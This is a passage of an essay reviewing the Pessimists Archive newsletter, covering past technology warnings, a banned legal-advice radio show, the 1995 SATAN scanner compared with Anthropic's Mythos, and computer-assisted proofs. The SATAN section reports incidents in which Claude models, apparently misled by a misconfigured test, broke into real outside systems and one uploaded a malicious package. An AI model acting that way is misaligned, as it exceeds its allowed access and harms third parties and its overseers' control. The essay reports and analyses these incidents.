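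People take an innovation for granted when it has lasted, and it is more likely to last if the worst warnings about it were wrong. A search that starts from bicycles, novels and radio will miss leaded gasoline, which public health experts warned about in the 1920s and governments eventually banned. If one warning in ten were right, a collection of the other nine would look much like a collection from a world where every warning was wrong. To measure how often warnings are right, someone would have to gather them without knowing how they had turned out, then count the ones that were right.

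Some warnings also look mistaken because people listened to them. In the interview *michael nielsen*, the scientist Michael Nielsen gives the example of the ozone layer. Countries agreed to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying it, and the layer has been recovering. Someone who saw only the frightening headlines and the later recovery could easily mistake the ozone hole for a false alarm. Nielsen says the episode left him with mixed feelings about predictions of doom, because people have worried about doom for centuries yet can be very good at rising to a challenge. The interviewer replies that this only works if people take each problem seriously.

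The October 2025 essay "The Doomers Were Right" goes further, arguing that many old warnings came true. The number that came true matters less for AI than it might seem, because the stakes differ from one warning to another. A one-in-ten chance of human extinction would be a reason to do a great deal, even if the other nine warnings were nonsense, whereas the same chance that crosswords are bad for people is no reason to do anything.

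A commenter on Hacker News made a different criticism after somebody cited Pessimists Archive in an argument. The commenter said that sorting people into optimists and pessimists about "technology" treats it as a single thing that develops outside human control. It also lumps together people who have little in common, such as opponents of vaccines and skeptics of AI. The Guardian essay is open to this criticism because it puts Kennedy's views on vaccines beside worries about brain implants, and the very strong evidence for vaccines has no bearing on whether implants are safe.

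Anslow does not think every fear of new technology is unfounded. The topics McBride lists from their discussion include ways to predict real technological risks more accurately. Anslow's point that alarmists are never penalized for being wrong partly answers the criticism about track records. If there is no penalty for false alarms, people will raise too many of them, which is a fair reason to discount a warning from someone who profits by it. But people who wrongly reassure the public are seldom penalized either, and some researchers who warn about AI have given up well-paid jobs to do so.

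### The newsletter in 2026

Pessimists Archive published less often in this period. It lists seven posts from mid-April to early August 2025, none for the rest of that year, and five from New Year's Day to mid-November 2026. One of the 2025 posts was an audio version of an essay about Apple. The project made the audio with Google's AI tool NotebookLM and said it had checked the recording for misquotations and other errors.

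The first and last of the 2026 posts are both about habits that were once criticized but are now seen as good. On January 1, Pessimists Archive looked at old New Year's resolutions and noted that some people once considered reading, cycling, playing chess and listening to the radio unhealthy or a waste of time. "Walkman Headphones: from Vice to Virtue" followed on November 10. Opinion has also changed in the other direction, as it did about cigarettes, which doctors once recommended in advertisements, so a habit's bad reputation today doesn't tell us how people will see it later.

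#### Legal advice by radio

*New York Once Banned Free Legal Advice Over Radio*, Anslow's March post for Pessimists Archive, is about the legal profession defending its trade. He responds to a proposed New York bill against using AI for legal aid with the story of *Good Will Court*, a radio program that gave on-air advice to real defendants, many of whom couldn't afford a lawyer. By 1936 NBC was broadcasting it nationally, and it was among the ten most popular shows in America.

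Bar associations in New York threatened to disbar the lawyers and judges who took part. The program's defenders told the state's supreme court that barring them would be a "gross interference with the freedom of speech". The court ruled that any attorney who gave free legal advice on the radio or in a newspaper would be guilty of professional misconduct. The sponsors left and the show went off the air.

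This is one of Anslow's better parallels, because the lawyers' financial interest was obvious and people who needed help lost access to it. But the people advising on *Good Will Court* were qualified lawyers and judges. An AI model is neither, and models have invented court cases that lawyers then cited. A rule can protect both lawyers' incomes and clients from bad advice, so showing the first motive doesn't rule out the second. Anslow makes a similar comparison in a 2025 post, between laboratory-grown meat and artificial ice, which the sellers of natural ice attacked as unnatural.

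#### SATAN and Mythos

In Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (June 17, 2026), Anslow compares Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that can find security flaws in software, with SATAN, a 1995 program whose name stood for Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. Anthropic had not made Mythos generally available. SATAN's creators, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, announced that they would give their program away on the internet to anyone who wanted it. An industry analyst compared this to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses.

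The program's name and its logo, drawn by the author Neil Gaiman, invited some of the panic, but the dispute was serious. Farmer admitted that the release would cause "serious damage to some people", but thought it would do more good than harm because it would force complacent administrators to fix their networks. Donn Parker, a veteran security expert, wanted tighter control over who got the program and expected to see the internet "completely wrecked". Farmer replied that Parker wanted to keep powerful tools, like magic swords, in the hands of "the computer gods". Efforts to control the program were already failing, since the hacker Kevin Mitnick had stolen a copy.

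Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, fired him. SATAN came out on April 5, and people downloaded it more than 10,000 times within a few weeks. A month later Parker conceded to the Los Angeles Times that the disaster had not happened yet. It never did, though Anslow adds that the internet also didn't become as secure as Farmer had hoped. In 1996 hackers renamed the CIA's website the "Central Stupidity Agency", and when Farmer used SATAN to check thousands of sites later that year, he found many unpatched flaws.

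The comparison holds for the basic choice of whether to release a tool to everyone or only to a trusted few, since both programs help attackers as well as defenders. Mitnick's theft is also a useful precedent, because whoever holds a restricted tool has to keep it from thieves. Anslow himself points out that Mythos, unlike SATAN, can repair the flaws it finds, and that only SATAN was available to every administrator.

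A bigger difference is what the two programs find. According to *What SATAN Is*, part of the program's documentation, SATAN looked for "well-known problems" already described in security advisories or other published work. It also came with tutorials that explained how to fix them. The Independent reported the same at the time, adding that the information had been hard to find and collate and that SATAN used "a primitive form of artificial intelligence" to make it accessible. In principle, a diligent administrator could therefore have closed every hole SATAN looked for before April 5. Mythos can find unpublished flaws that have no fix yet. Giving it to everyone at once would start a race between attackers and defenders, which makes a period of restricted access much easier to justify than it was for SATAN.

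The other difference became clearer after the post appeared. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic explained in its September report, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

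SATAN examined the systems a person pointed it at and listed their flaws. Farmer and Parker argued about what people would do with it, and neither had to worry about what it might do by itself. SATAN's successful release is therefore weak evidence about releasing a model like Mythos. But the incidents don't simply support Parker's side, because they happened while the developer was testing its own models. Restricting a powerful tool to a few experts wasn't enough to prevent them.

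The post ends with the question of whether there is a lesson in Farmer's story, "Or is it different this time?" It is different this time on both of these points.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech organization that defends expression "from books to code", sponsored the post. The post discloses the sponsorship at the top and bottom, and FIRE's message at the end lists AI policy among the areas where it fights censorship. Like the Charles Koch Institute when it supported the podcast, FIRE had its own view on the question the post raises.

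#### The computer proof of 1976

Anslow's October post, "The 1st Time Machines Mogged Mathematicians" ("mogged" is internet slang for "outclassed"), is about the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the infinite number of possible maps to a finite set of cases. That set was still far too large for a person to work through, so they programmed a computer to do it, which took more than 1,000 hours. It was the first major theorem proved with a computer, and mathematicians argued fiercely about whether to accept a proof that no person could check by hand.

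Under the title, Anslow asks, "Remind you of anything?" The previous month, OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians had found a "singularity" (a point where the solution breaks down) in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

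Mathematicians had to decide in 1976 how far to trust a machine, and they got used to it. But Appel and Haken devised the proof, and the computer carried out their instructions. In 2026 the agents did much of the work that Appel and Haken had done themselves. The earlier episode can therefore help someone asking whether a proof is correct, but it is less help to a mathematician who wants to know what work will be left.

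### Accounts, sponsors and supporters

Pessimists Archive still posts its clippings on X as @PessimistsArc, the account Devcon lists beside Anslow's name. The archive is also on Bluesky. Anslow's personal account on X is @LouisAnslow.

In the June post, Pessimists Archive asked readers for money to help it publish more through 2026 and beyond. It offered a subscription on Substack at $20 a month and a larger "patron" tier at $100 a month on X or $1,000 a year on Substack. It also said it could take tax-deductible donations through other nonprofits. On its website, it invites offers to advertise or to license its material.

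Organizations also support Pessimists Archive, which says on its website that they do so "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". That aim is narrower than the rational debate the project says it wants, because such a debate might sometimes end with people deciding against a technology.
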